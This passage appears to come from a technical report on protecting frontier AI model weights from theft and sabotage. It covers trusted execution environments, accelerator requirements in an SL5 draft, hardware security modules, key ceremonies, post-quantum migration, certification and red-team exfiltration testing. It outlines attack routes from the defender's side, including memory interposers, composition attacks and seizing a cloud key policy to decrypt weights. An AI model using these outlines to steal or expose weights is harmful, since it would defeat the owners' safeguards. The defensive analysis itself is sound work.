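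The other solution is to use fused kernels, the larger combined programs mentioned earlier. In the best case, the host can request the model's next token but not any intermediate step. Reviewers then have to verify a few large programs and the ways a host could combine them. A lab can start on this without waiting for a chip maker, although writing and checking the programs takes a lot of work.

Both approaches suit a finished model, which repeats nearly the same steps for every token. They are harder to apply to training, and harder still to apply to interpretability research, because researchers want to see the intermediate values that a fused kernel hides. Until someone shows that either approach can handle these uses, a lab could use fused kernels only for its internal model service and protect research jobs with code review and the outbound limit.

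### What the SL5 draft asks of future chips

Version 0.1 requires accelerators in a Weight Enclave to protect the model even if the host is hostile and someone attacks the hardware. Current NVIDIA chips meet some of its requirements.

| Demand in the SL5 draft | Current NVIDIA hardware | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| An identity built in at the factory, protected key storage and attestation | Each GPU has a fused identity key that only its security processor can use | Largely |
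| Firmware that runs only with the manufacturer's signature | The GPU checks signatures as it starts | Largely |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Blackwell covers 8 GPUs and Vera Rubin covers 72, but larger clusters need other encryption between groups | Partly |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | The GPU blocks the host, but Blackwell's isolation depends on the processor's TEE | Partly |
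| Data that stays encrypted until it reaches the accelerator | The processor's TEE decrypts the weights first | No |
| Signatures on every operation, and protection against composition attacks | Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE to verify code, and has no defence against composition | No |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores | Dense packaging makes probing difficult, but NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks | No |

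Removing the dependence on the processor would help most, because the interposer attacks and the AMD software attacks all target processors. An intruder who controlled the host could still stop the job or attempt a composition attack.

Thiergart and colleagues want labs to write these requirements into purchase contracts and raise them well before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. They are unsure whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time, which is reasonable given a target of 2028 or 2029. A lab with a very large order has more influence than most customers, and several labs asking for the same features would have even more.

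### Enclosures that erase their secrets

An accelerator could also sit inside an enclosure that erases the accelerator's keys and data when it detects drilling, cutting or opening. The SL5 draft mentions erasure as a possible response to tampering but does not prescribe a design. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a proposed design that combines such an enclosure with a separate processor that enforces rules on how the accelerator is used. It is mainly meant to let outsiders verify compliance with AI rules, but the enclosure would also hinder a thief.

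False alarms become a problem at the scale of a frontier cluster. If each of 100,000 enclosures raised one false alarm per century, the cluster would have:

100,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000 false alarms a year, or about 2.7 a day

If each false alarm stopped a training run for ten minutes while staff restored a checkpoint, the run would lose about 27 minutes a day, or 2% of its time, which is tolerable. If each enclosure had one false alarm every ten years, the run would lose nearly a fifth of its time, and managers would soon want the alarms turned off. The enclosure also has to let coolant and power in, and every repair means opening it or replacing the whole unit.

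### Checking hardware before it goes in

Tamper protection in the data hall comes too late if someone altered the hardware at the factory or in transit. The draft calls for physical inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. It also calls for labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that they block the host, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware.

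Sampling works well against widespread tampering and badly against a few altered chips. If a spy service altered 10 of 100,000 accelerators and the lab inspected 1% of them, the chance of picking at least one would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10, or 10%

To reach 95%, the lab would have to inspect about 26,000 chips. Even then, the inspectors would have to recognise the alteration, which is doubtful if it is inside the silicon. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme offers more control over manufacturing, but private companies can use it only when they work on government contracts.

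Looking for interposers is much easier because they occupy a visible place in the server. At five minutes per server:

12,500 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,040 hours

One person could do that in about six months, and a small team in a few weeks. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampered memory modules as another means of attack, and a visual check would probably miss one that looks normal. The lab could reduce that risk by buying modules from several unrelated suppliers and randomly choosing where to install each one.

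### Can a guarded building make up for weak chips?

Intel and AMD expect whoever runs the data centre to keep attackers away from the servers. *TEE Anchor* also says that tightly guarded sites resist interposers better. Relying on physical security is reasonable for a lab that owns its building. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated their attack on cryptocurrency systems that let almost anyone join with their own machine, so the attacker could work undisturbed at home. Fitting an interposer would be much harder in a data hall with vestibules, escorts and two-person rules, and nobody has publicly tested the attacks in such a facility.

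A hardened building doesn't stop software attacks on the processor, hardware altered before delivery, or forged attestations from a machine elsewhere. Its security also depends on the people inside being trustworthy.

Today's chips cannot make up for a weakly guarded building, because an attacker can defeat their protections with $159 of parts. A lab therefore cannot rely on them to let it rent space almost anywhere. Future accelerators might protect the weights in such a building, but not the training run, which anyone with access to the power supply could stop.

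| Attacker | Guarded building | Today's TEEs | Accelerators that meet the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder who controls the host | Does not help | Usually stop the theft, unless a flaw like Fabricked is open | Should stop it even if the processor's TEE fails |
| Burglar | Usually stops the theft | May fail | Should stop it |
| Bribed repair technician | Stops the theft if the escort notices | May fail | Should stop it |
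| Supplier who alters hardware | Helps only if inspectors find the change | May fail | Fail if the change is inside the accelerator |
| Two corrupt custodians | Does not stop them | May fail | Stop a hardware attack but not misuse of their authority |
| Saboteur with a pass | Limits access to some equipment | Do not help | Do not help |

The risk from the technician and the custodians is the best reason for a well-guarded lab to want better chips. An interposer takes minutes to fit, and repair crews open servers every day. The technician also needs an accomplice or malware to control the host's software, so the lab should never give one person both physical access to a server and control of its host's software. If an intelligence service has a 10% chance of getting a device into a server and a 10% chance of taking over its host, its chance of doing both is 1% if the two are independent, but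 10% if recruiting one employee provides both.

Even with better chips, two custodians could steal the weights by approving a program that leaks them slowly, adding an outside machine to the list of trusted chips, or releasing a key and walking out with an encrypted drive. A chip cannot detect that the two people giving a valid approval are working for someone else, so the lab depends on having separate teams give separate approvals and on controlling the keys tightly.

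## Keeping the keys in hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) holds the keys and usually does the cryptographic work as well, as *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) explains. A server sends the HSM data and a request to decrypt it. The HSM checks who is asking, does the calculation inside its own case and returns only the result. Most servers contain a much smaller related device, the trusted platform module (TPM), which holds keys unique to that server and stores the hashes recorded during measured boot. A TPM helps to show what one machine has loaded, but it is far too slow to serve keys to a whole cluster.

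### What the four FIPS levels add

The US government certifies cryptographic devices under FIPS 140-3, a standard published in 2019. Its four levels are unrelated to RAND's five Security Levels.

| FIPS 140-3 level | Physical protection | Who can give commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts; a program with no special hardware can qualify | Anyone with access to the device |
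| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | People or programs in a recognised role, such as administrator |
| 3 | A strong case, and circuits that erase the keys if someone opens a cover or door | Identified individuals |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole device that detect a break-in from any direction and erase the keys, plus defences against abnormal voltage and temperature | Identified individuals who prove their identity in more than one way |

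The important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. A broken seal on a Level 2 device shows that someone opened it, but by then the thief may have the key, whereas a Level 3 device erases the key first. At Level 4, a typical design wraps the circuits in a fine conductive mesh, so that a drill breaks or shorts a wire and triggers the erasure. Erasure works well for an HSM because a key is only 32 bytes long and can be wiped almost instantly.

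FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is a sensible minimum for the key to a frontier model, and the SL5 draft already sets it for network encryptors. In its SL5 benchmark, RAND asks for an enclosure at "Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3 stops at Level 4, so RAND presumably meant Level 4. RAND also warns that meeting the standard may not be enough and recommends consulting national security agencies.

A FIPS level describes how well the device resists attack, not whether its owner uses it sensibly, so a Level 4 HSM will still decrypt data for a thief who has an administrator's valid password and card.

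### Envelope encryption

An HSM is too slow to encrypt a model directly. If it handled 100 megabytes a second, a 2-terabyte file would take more than five hours. Envelope encryption avoids this by giving the HSM only the keys to process. Suppose a lab saves a checkpoint that contains just the 2 terabytes of weights:

1. A machine inside the protected environment splits the file into 4,000 pieces of 500 megabytes.
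2. It creates a new 256-bit data key for each piece and encrypts the piece with it.
3. It sends the data keys to the HSM, which encrypts, or "wraps", each one with a master key that never leaves the HSM.
4. It stores each wrapped key beside its piece and erases the readable data keys.

A wrapped key takes up about 40 bytes, so the HSM handles 160 kilobytes instead of 2 terabytes. To load the checkpoint, the HSM has to unwrap 4,000 keys. At an assumed 1,000 operations a second:

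4,000 ÷ 1,000 = 4 seconds

The full 18-terabyte checkpoint, with its training averages, would have 36,000 pieces and take 36 seconds.

The lab has to split the file anyway because of a limit in AES-GCM, the most common way of encrypting large files. AES-GCM generates a stream of random-looking 16-byte blocks and combines them with the data. It numbers the blocks with a 32-bit counter, so the stream can last for:

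2³² × 16 bytes = 64 GiB, or about 69 gigabytes

After that the stream would repeat, and anyone comparing two stretches of data encrypted with the same part of the stream could start to work out both. A 2-terabyte file therefore needs at least 30 pieces. Using 4,000 pieces lets many machines load the model at once. Giving each piece its own key also removes the risk that two pieces accidentally share a stream.

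AES-GCM helps against sabotage by adding to each piece a tag that reveals any later change. But the tag doesn't show whether a piece is current. A saboteur could swap in the same piece from last week's checkpoint, along with its wrapped key, and it would decrypt normally. The lab can prevent this by including the checkpoint's number and the piece's position when it calculates the tag.

### Releasing a key to one machine

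The readable data keys must reach the machine that will run the model and nobody else. A key management service (KMS) decides who may use a key, with the HSM behind it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a procedure for releasing keys, which works like this with an HSM:

1. The machine's TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt it.
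2. The TEE obtains an attestation report from the hardware, with the temporary public key included in the signed part.
3. It sends the report and the wrapped data keys to the key service. The host passes the messages along but cannot read them.
4. The key service carries out the attestation checks described earlier, including the one against the lab's list of its own chips.
5. The HSM unwraps the data keys and encrypts them again with the TEE's public key.
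6. The TEE decrypts the data keys and uses them to open the pieces.

An administrator who copies the reply gets nothing useful, because the private key exists only inside that one TEE. The key service should also send a new random number at the start and require the report to include it, so that no one can present an old report.

The fourth step is the most delicate, because the HSM usually cannot verify attestation. If the checks run on an ordinary server, an intruder there can skip them and give the HSM their own public key. The HSM would then deliver the data keys to the intruder without revealing its master key. Some HSMs can run a customer's program inside their protected case, and the checks belong there if the lab can manage it. If not, the key service's server needs as much protection as the machines that hold the weights.

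Large services also have to limit the number of requests. If a lab starts 1,000 copies of the model and each needs all 4,000 keys:

1,000 × 4,000 ÷ 1,000 = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

The lab can add a checkpoint key between the master key and the data keys. The HSM then unwraps one key for each copy, which takes a second in total, and each TEE unwraps the 4,000 data keys itself. But this gives every TEE access to the whole checkpoint. When a training job spreads the weights over 40 servers, giving each server only the 100 keys it needs is safer, because a break-in at one server then exposes only 2.5% of the weights.

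### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | Easy to set up, often with built-in support for checking attestation | Whoever controls the lab's cloud account can change the rules |
| A machine belonging to the model's owner | A stolen cloud account cannot change its rules | The owner has to build it securely, check attestations correctly and protect the connection |
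| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the protected environment | The lab still has to build it, a restart may destroy the key, and there is no certified HSM |

The cloud service is convenient, but a single stolen account can defeat it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example on Amazon's cloud:

1. An attacker takes over an administrator's account.
2. The attacker searches the account's storage and finds the encrypted weights.
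3. The attacker looks up which master key protects them.
4. With one edit to that key's access policy, the attacker gains permission to decrypt.
5. The attacker asks the key service to unwrap the data keys, then decrypts the weights.

The key service grants access to whoever its policy allows, without their having to know the key. An attacker who changes the policy can therefore gain access without breaking any encryption, opening the HSM or moving the master key. The lab can make this harder by requiring several people to approve policy changes, but that only works if the administrator who changes the policy cannot also turn the requirement off.

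RAND's SL3 already rules out the standard arrangement, in which cloud customers share with one another the devices that hold their encryption keys. It requires the lab to use dedicated devices.

A lab that owns its data centre can avoid much of the difficulty of running its own key service. It can put the service on the same isolated network as the weights, avoiding the internet connections that worry Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The lab still has to write the attestation checks, and a small mistake there could be as damaging as a stolen password.

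### Why the top levels want the key inside the TEE

At SL4 and above, RAND calls for the TEE to generate the key that encrypts the weights and to be the only place that stores it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this effectively requires a key service inside the TEE. Anyone with enough authority over an outside key service can make it release a key to the wrong machine, but no administrator or cloud company can hand over a key that has never existed outside the TEE.

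Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key held in one disappears when the machine stops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping one TEE running constantly with the key in its encrypted memory, but a power cut would then destroy the lab's access to its own model. Some TEEs also lack a suitable source of secret random numbers, which the service needs to create a key that nobody can guess.

The lab would also lose the tamper response of a certified HSM. RAND says the TEE must resist physical attacks, but today's processors don't meet that condition. A lab that followed RAND's rule about keys but ignored the one about physical attacks would weaken its security, because it would move its most valuable secret from a device that erases itself when tampered with into server memory that someone can attack with $159 of parts.

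On current hardware, the better choice is probably an HSM on the lab's isolated network that releases keys only to TEEs the lab has checked. This does not meet RAND's wording for SL4, but it keeps the master key in the best-protected device available. The lab can move the key into the accelerators once they have the tamper protection that the SL5 draft requires.

RAND also proposes putting the whole model into a new kind of HSM. Chip makers would build accelerators inside tamper-proof cases. The hardware would let people run or fine-tune the model but would have no command for reading out the weights. RAND compares this to the protection of the master keys that verify websites' identities, and considers it far more robust than its other proposals. In 2024 RAND knew of no working example. The designers would have to decide how such devices could copy a model to one another, combine their updates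 during training and prevent a user from inferring the weights from the model's answers. These questions don't arise for an HSM that holds only keys, because it performs only a few simple operations.

### After the key leaves the HSM

The HSM protects a key only until it releases that key. In the example, unwrapping takes 4 seconds, but the unencrypted weights may then stay in accelerator memory throughout a 90-day training run. A thief who can read that memory can copy the weights without a key.

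The accelerators are therefore the weak point once the model is running, as is the host processor's TEE in designs that decrypt the weights there first. A lab might own six HSMs and 100,000 accelerators. Replacing six Level 3 HSMs with Level 4 ones would be cheap, but it would not make the accelerators more secure. HSMs still greatly improve the security of stored copies of the weights, such as those in backups, drives in transit and old checkpoints.

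### Creating the master key

Whoever is present when an HSM creates its master key could undermine everything that depends on it later. Organisations therefore create important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure in front of witnesses. For a lab with two sites, it could go as follows:

1. Staff unpack a new HSM in a secure room and compare its seals and serial number with the manufacturer's records.
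2. They install approved firmware, and the HSM generates the master key inside its case.
3. The HSM issues smart cards to five custodians and sets a rule that any three must be present for sensitive commands.
4. Staff transfer an encrypted copy of the key to a second HSM, which will go to the other site, and test that it can unwrap a sample.
5. Everyone signs the record, and each custodian locks their card in a different safe.

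A rule of this kind is called a quorum. One way to enforce it is to split a secret mathematically, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a quorum of three, the HSM hides the secret *s* in a curve:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

It picks *a* and *b* at random and gives each custodian one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore *s*. Two points fit a different curve for every possible value of *s*, so two custodians who cheat learn nothing. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, so that the points give no hint of the secret's size.)

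The size of the quorum is a compromise between security and convenience. If each custodian is available 90% of the time, at least three of the five can attend 99.1% of the time, but all five only 59% of the time. With the 0.1% yearly chance of recruitment assumed earlier, the chance that a foreign service recruits three of the five is about:

10 × 0.001³ = 0.00000001, or one in 100 million

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five. The true chance is higher because one recruit can help recruit the next, and a government could threaten several custodians at once.

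### Quorums, offline keys and logs

Three custodians can't come in every time a training run restarts, which may be every day. The lab should use the quorum to set the rules and let the HSM apply them automatically. Custodians would have to approve adding a program to the list, changing the access policy, updating the HSM firmware, and backing up or deleting the master key. A server that passes attestation under those rules could then get its keys at any hour without a custodian. This also prevents the policy edit described above, as long as the HSM itself enforces the quorum. RAND's SL3 requires several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each copy of the full weights.

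Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline, or "cold", and connecting it only when someone needs to decrypt the weights. If a finished model's weights are loaded once every three weeks and the key service is connected for ten minutes each time, an attacker can reach it only 0.03% of the time. This arrangement does not suit a training run that might restart at any moment, but the lab could keep only the latest checkpoint's key online and the keys to older checkpoints offline. An intruder who took over the key service could still decrypt the latest checkpoint, but not the older ones.

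The key service should record every key it releases. A full checkpoint has 36,000 pieces, so a run that restarts twice in a day should produce 72,000 entries. If the log shows 108,000, someone has opened a third checkpoint. Counting could miss a slower theft, because a thief who unwrapped 100 extra keys a day would raise the daily total by just 0.14% but could collect the 4,000 that protect the weights in 40 days. The software should therefore match each release to an approved job. RAND's SL4 also calls for logs that nobody can edit, for instance by sending them through a data diode to a separate network.

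### Rotation, destruction and recovery

Replacing a key regularly limits how much one stolen key can open. New checkpoints get new data keys anyway, so the main question is how often to replace the master key. Envelope encryption makes this quick. If the lab keeps 100 full checkpoints, the HSM has to unwrap each data key and wrap it again:

100 × 36,000 × 2 ÷ 1,000 = 7,200 seconds, or 2 hours

Decrypting and re-encrypting the data would take about three days at 7 gigabytes per second. But rewrapping doesn't help if a thief already has the data keys, or has both the old master key and the old wrapped keys. After a suspected break-in, the lab has to re-encrypt the files as well, though this cannot protect copies the thief has already taken.

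Destroying a key is the fastest way to delete a model. Once the master key is gone, nobody can open the encrypted files, including any stolen copies that the thief has not yet decrypted. The lab should use a different master key for each group of checkpoints so that it can delete one group without losing the others.

A saboteur could use the same command to destroy months of work, so deletion should require the quorum and a waiting period of at least several days. Tamper response protects the keys during an armed break-in, when a lab could not wait that long. An HSM that someone forces open erases its own copy at once, while the copy at the other site survives.

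Backups seem to conflict with RAND's SL5, which allows no alternative way to retrieve a key. If someone loses it, the data is lost forever. RAND has a good reason, since attackers often find it easier to trick a help desk into resetting a password than to break the system. But a 90-day run on the example cluster uses $432 million of computing, and no sensible lab would let one faulty HSM destroy the result. The best reading is that a lab may keep the key in several HSMs under the same quorum, but may not create an easier way in. If three HSMs each have a 2% chance of failing in a year, all three will fail with a probability of:

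0.02³ = 0.000008

Hardware security modules may not fail independently. A bad firmware update could disable all of a lab's modules in one evening, so the lab should update one at a time and test it before updating the next.

### Which algorithms will have to change

An HSM protects a key against copying, but an attacker might still break the algorithm that uses it. AES is a lesser concern. According to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*, the NSA's newest approved set of algorithms, CNSA 2.0, keeps AES-256. A quantum computer using the best known general search would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key, so the lab does not have to re-encrypt its checkpoints.

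Quantum computers threaten public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. A large quantum computer could reverse the calculations behind the older schemes, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The key-release procedure uses public-key cryptography to deliver the data keys and sign the attestation.

| Job | Usual method today | CNSA 2.0 method | Difficulty of changing |
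|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting pieces and wrapping data keys inside the HSM | AES-256 | AES-256 | No change needed |
| Sending data keys to a TEE and setting up secure connections | Elliptic curves or RSA | ML-KEM-1024 | Mostly software updates |
| Signing programs and firmware | Elliptic curves or RSA | ML-DSA-87 | The lab must sign everything again, and devices must accept the new signatures |
| Signing attestation reports | Mostly elliptic curves | ML-DSA-87 | May require new chips |

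A spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, but would need both the encrypted pieces and the message that delivered their keys. Model weights lose value quickly, so a lab that expected quantum computers in the 2030s had little reason to rush to adopt quantum-resistant encryption to protect them.

### The warnings of late 2026

Two sets of findings by AI models have made that relaxed view harder to defend. They concern different algorithms and are easy to confuse.

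On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results from an internal research model, including a new quantum attack on lattice problems. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new standards meant to resist quantum computers, depend on such problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, found that at the sizes the standards use, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical. The attack matters in the long term because larger keys would add less security than experts had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack and recommends that everyone keep moving to the new standards.

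The other findings concern older cryptography that is already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government before making the statement. They say the weaknesses do not affect the new standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods. Both companies now plan to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to replace it in critical systems sooner.

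That decision is better evidence of how serious the findings are than the careful wording is. The two companies know what the weaknesses are and own some of the world's most valuable model weights. A lab without that knowledge should assume that any of its older public-key algorithms could be affected, and that a rival state with strong AI models could find the same weaknesses.

Three days before the joint statement, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new algorithms, citing the AI companies' discoveries as one reason. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. For the most important systems at civilian agencies, MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives deadlines of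 the end of 2030 for key exchange and the end of 2031 for signatures. These dates don't bind a private lab protecting its own model, but a lab that takes the joint statement seriously would need to finish its move before 2030.

### Replacing algorithms in an AI data centre

The lab should first list every place where it uses public-key cryptography. It should then turn to the connections that leave the building, because an outsider can record them. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* explains that the quickest improvement is often a change of settings on servers that support TLS 1.3, the current standard for secure connections. These servers can then use a hybrid key exchange, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid is a good choice because some findings cast doubt on the old kind of algorithm and others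 on the new kind.

The key-release procedure should then switch to ML-KEM-1024 for delivering data keys, ideally also in a hybrid. CIRG advises users to choose the highest security level they can, and ML-KEM-1024 offers the highest level in its standard. The lab can avoid using public keys between its own HSMs. Couriers can carry a shared AES-256 key, divided among several smart cards, to both sites, and the HSMs can use it to protect everything they send each other.

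Signatures take longer to replace. The lab has to create new signing keys in another ceremony, re-sign every approved program and then remove the old keys from each device's trusted list. If the old keys stay on the list, an attacker who can forge an old signature can bypass the new ones. The new signatures also need more memory, which small security processors may not have. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a common elliptic-curve one.

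The hardest part is the root of trust, the component and built-in key on which all later checks depend. Bartock and colleagues point out that the best way to protect it is to make it unchangeable, but then nobody can repair it. The NSA warns that such hardware may have to be replaced. Anyone who learned to forge signatures from a chip's built-in identity key could impersonate the chip to the key service, and no software update would fix this. Replacing 100,000 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $3 billion.

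NIST uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to replace algorithms without losing security or stopping operations. A lab ordering accelerators now can best secure this ability by requiring, in the purchase contract, quantum-resistant signatures for firmware and attestation, and enough spare memory to add another algorithm later. The lab could also ask for hash-based signatures, which NIST has also standardised and which do not depend on lattices. Until such chips arrive, the isolated network and the list of owned chips remain the main defences against a forged attestation.

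## Checking and certifying that the protection works

A lab can publish a description of its walls, access lists and key ceremonies, but outsiders can't tell from the description whether any of it works. The lab has good reason to keep the detailed evidence confidential, because a list of unfixed weaknesses would help a thief. Customers, insurers and governments therefore have to rely on a few assessors who inspect the site, examine the evidence and report a conclusion.

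### Who approves the building

A government accrediting official inspects the finished SCIF and signs its accreditation. The accreditation shows that the walls, doors, alarms and any shielding met the rules on the day of the inspection. Officials reinspect the room periodically and must approve any changes to its perimeter. An AI campus could need new approvals often, because a new row of racks may mean new coolant pipes through the wall. An inspection also won't find malware on a management controller or a custodian who works for a foreign government.

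Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft, from March 2026, gives the official's job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues also let the company set the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5 protection. The company vets its own staff too, so it makes three decisions that the government makes for classified intelligence: which secrets need protection, who can be trusted with them and whether the room is secure enough.

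There is a practical case for this, because government accreditation is meant to protect government secrets and officials have little reason to inspect a room that holds none. Contractors that do hold government secrets complain of waiting 12 to 18 months for accreditation.

The trouble is the pressure on the security officer. Suppose the officer refuses to approve a finished hall of 100,000 GPUs and the repairs take 30 days. At the earlier price for idle GPUs, the refusal costs:

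30 × $4.8 million = $144 million

Unlike a government official, the officer works for the executives who would have to explain that loss. A later draft could require a second signature from an inspector the company cannot dismiss, along with a written record of every waiver. A lab that also does classified work could ask its government customer to accredit the hall.

The SL5 Task Force is still developing its rules for facilities. The NIST (2026) programme for a July workshop on AI data centre security lists a Task Force talk on "AI705", an overlay on ICD 705 for secure work areas and protection against emissions.

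### Certificates for cryptographic devices

Outsiders can check HSMs and network encryptors more easily because a public certification system already exists for them. The manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test the device against FIPS 140-3, and NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program reviews the results. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe the programme as validating third parties' assertions, so the government does not normally take the device apart.

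A normal certificate lasts five years. In 2024, the programme also offered two-year interim certificates after a less rigorous review, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*. Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, were due to expire on 22 September 2026. An outsider should therefore ask for the certificate's type and date as well as its level.

Long waits have been a serious obstacle, but the queue is shrinking. In a conference presentation, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that the programme had about 15 people to handle them. The total fell to 217 by 10 August 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) and to 181 by 30 November (NIST, *Modules In Process List*, 2026).

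Two modules that reached the final stage in mid-2026 show how slow the process had been. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a security component of Amazon's Nitro system records at least 329 days waiting for a reviewer, then 48 days of review and comments. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel network module records 250 and 91 days for the same steps.

Newer submissions usually reach a reviewer much sooner. Only 13 modules were waiting for a reviewer on 30 November, and nine had joined the queue since 28 October. The other four, all from SK hynix, had waited 11 to 16 months. That delay may be specific to the company, since a module cannot enter review until its laboratory has paid a fee.

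Review still takes months. Entrust's nShield 5s HSM had been in review since 30 July. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that a module with quantum-resistant algorithms had entered the queue on 19 May, and expected a certificate by year's end. After 195 days, the module was still in the comment stage. A lab that wants a newly designed HSM should probably allow six to nine months after the testing laboratory submits its report.

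A certificate covers only particular versions of the hardware and firmware, so these delays mean that a lab that installs a manufacturer's security fix may have to run an uncertified version for months. The lab should usually install the fix anyway and record why, because a known security flaw is worse than a gap in certification. The certificate also doesn't cover the key service in front of the HSM.

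### Keeping a record of attestations

One attestation report describes one machine at one moment. To provide evidence about a whole facility, the lab has to collect reports from every machine and keep them. If each of the example cluster's 12,500 servers sends a report every hour, the log grows by:

12,500 × 24 = 300,000 entries a day

Software can compare each entry with the list of approved programs, but an outsider also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the log. The lab can include in each entry a hash of the previous one, and give an auditor the latest hash every day. That hash is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the model. If anyone later changes or deletes an old entry, recomputing the hashes from the log will no longer produce the one the auditor holds.

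A server that never sends a report leaves no gap in this chain. The auditor therefore has to compare the log with purchase records and the lab's list of its own chips, then count the machines in a few randomly chosen racks.

Hourly attestation reports can also miss an attack that happens after a machine starts. The SL5 draft bases attestation on measurements that the accelerator takes at startup, so a machine that has run for six weeks still sends the same measurements. An attacker who breaks into a running program may leave them unchanged. Restarting machines regularly would remove malware that exists only in memory, but each restart interrupts the training run.

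### Trying to steal a dummy model

An exfiltration test checks whether data can leave a Weight Enclave faster than the lab intends, and whether anyone notices. The lab puts a file of random numbers in the enclave, gives testers control of a machine there and asks them to get the file out. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, a 10-gigabyte file should take:

80,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

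If the file arrives sooner, the limit has failed. How quickly staff raise the alarm matters just as much. If they take three days to notice, about 32 gigabytes can leave, or 11% of the 290-gigabyte compressed model described earlier.

This test takes few enough resources to repeat every month and after any change to the network equipment. It must never use real weights, because a successful test would then be a real theft.

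A run of failed attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose testers make 20 independent attempts and all of them fail. With 95% confidence, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14, or 14%

Showing that an attack has less than a 1% chance of success would take about 300 failed attempts in a row by testers. Even that result would apply only to attackers who use the same methods as the testers.

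### Red teams and borrowed advantages

A red team tests the whole facility by acting as an attacker. It might send staff fake emails, follow someone through a door or try to fit an interposer during a repair. This can reveal problems between departments that separate inspections miss, such as a guard admitting anyone with a printed work order.

A successful break-in is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one is weak evidence of safety against a state. Ten testers working for three months put in 30 person-months. RAND's OC4 attacker has 100 people for a year:

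100 × 12 ÷ 30 = 40 times as much work

The lab can narrow this gap by giving the testers advantages that a state would have had to obtain for itself. One test could start with full control of a host computer, and another with a custodian's badge and password. Each would check whether the remaining layers hold after one has failed.

Such tests also show whether the layers are independent. If an SL4 facility has four layers and each fails against 30% of attacks, the chance that all four fail is:

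0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%

If the testers find one administrator's account that opens all four, the real figure could be close to 30%. Finding that account would help the lab more than another month of testing the front door.

A full exercise once a year is a reasonable minimum, with extra tests after major changes and a retest of every repair. The testers will learn the best ways into the building, so they need vetting. Government teams may know methods that private firms do not. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), suggests giving AI developers more access to government penetration testing.

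### What a proof can establish

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of failures, including those in cases that nobody tested. A lab might prove, for example, that its key service never releases a key without a valid attestation. RAND's August 2026 design for inference data centres uses such proofs for the components that need the highest assurance.

Large systems are much harder. The first proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel verified in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines of accelerator software would need:

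1,000,000 ÷ 8,700 × 20 ≈ 2,300 person-years

AI models can now write many computer-checked proofs, so labour is becoming less of an obstacle to using them, but people still have to decide what to prove. If the specification limits what leaves through the network but omits the management port, even a perfect proof will leave that port open. Outsiders can't verify closed firmware this way. A proof about software also assumes that the hardware behaves as expected, which is false if an attacker has installed an interposer.

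A proof doesn't expire, but it applies only to the exact code and specification it was written for, so engineers have to run it again after every change. Proofs therefore suit a site with fixed software far better than a research cluster.

RAND also surveyed experts in 2026 about the wider use of these methods. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the survey aimed to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on.

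### Four ways to organise the checking

Somebody has to decide which of this evidence a lab must produce and what happens if it fails. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI and cybersecurity. They found that a regime works less well when its leadership, requirements, checks or enforcement is weak, and they set out four options for AI.

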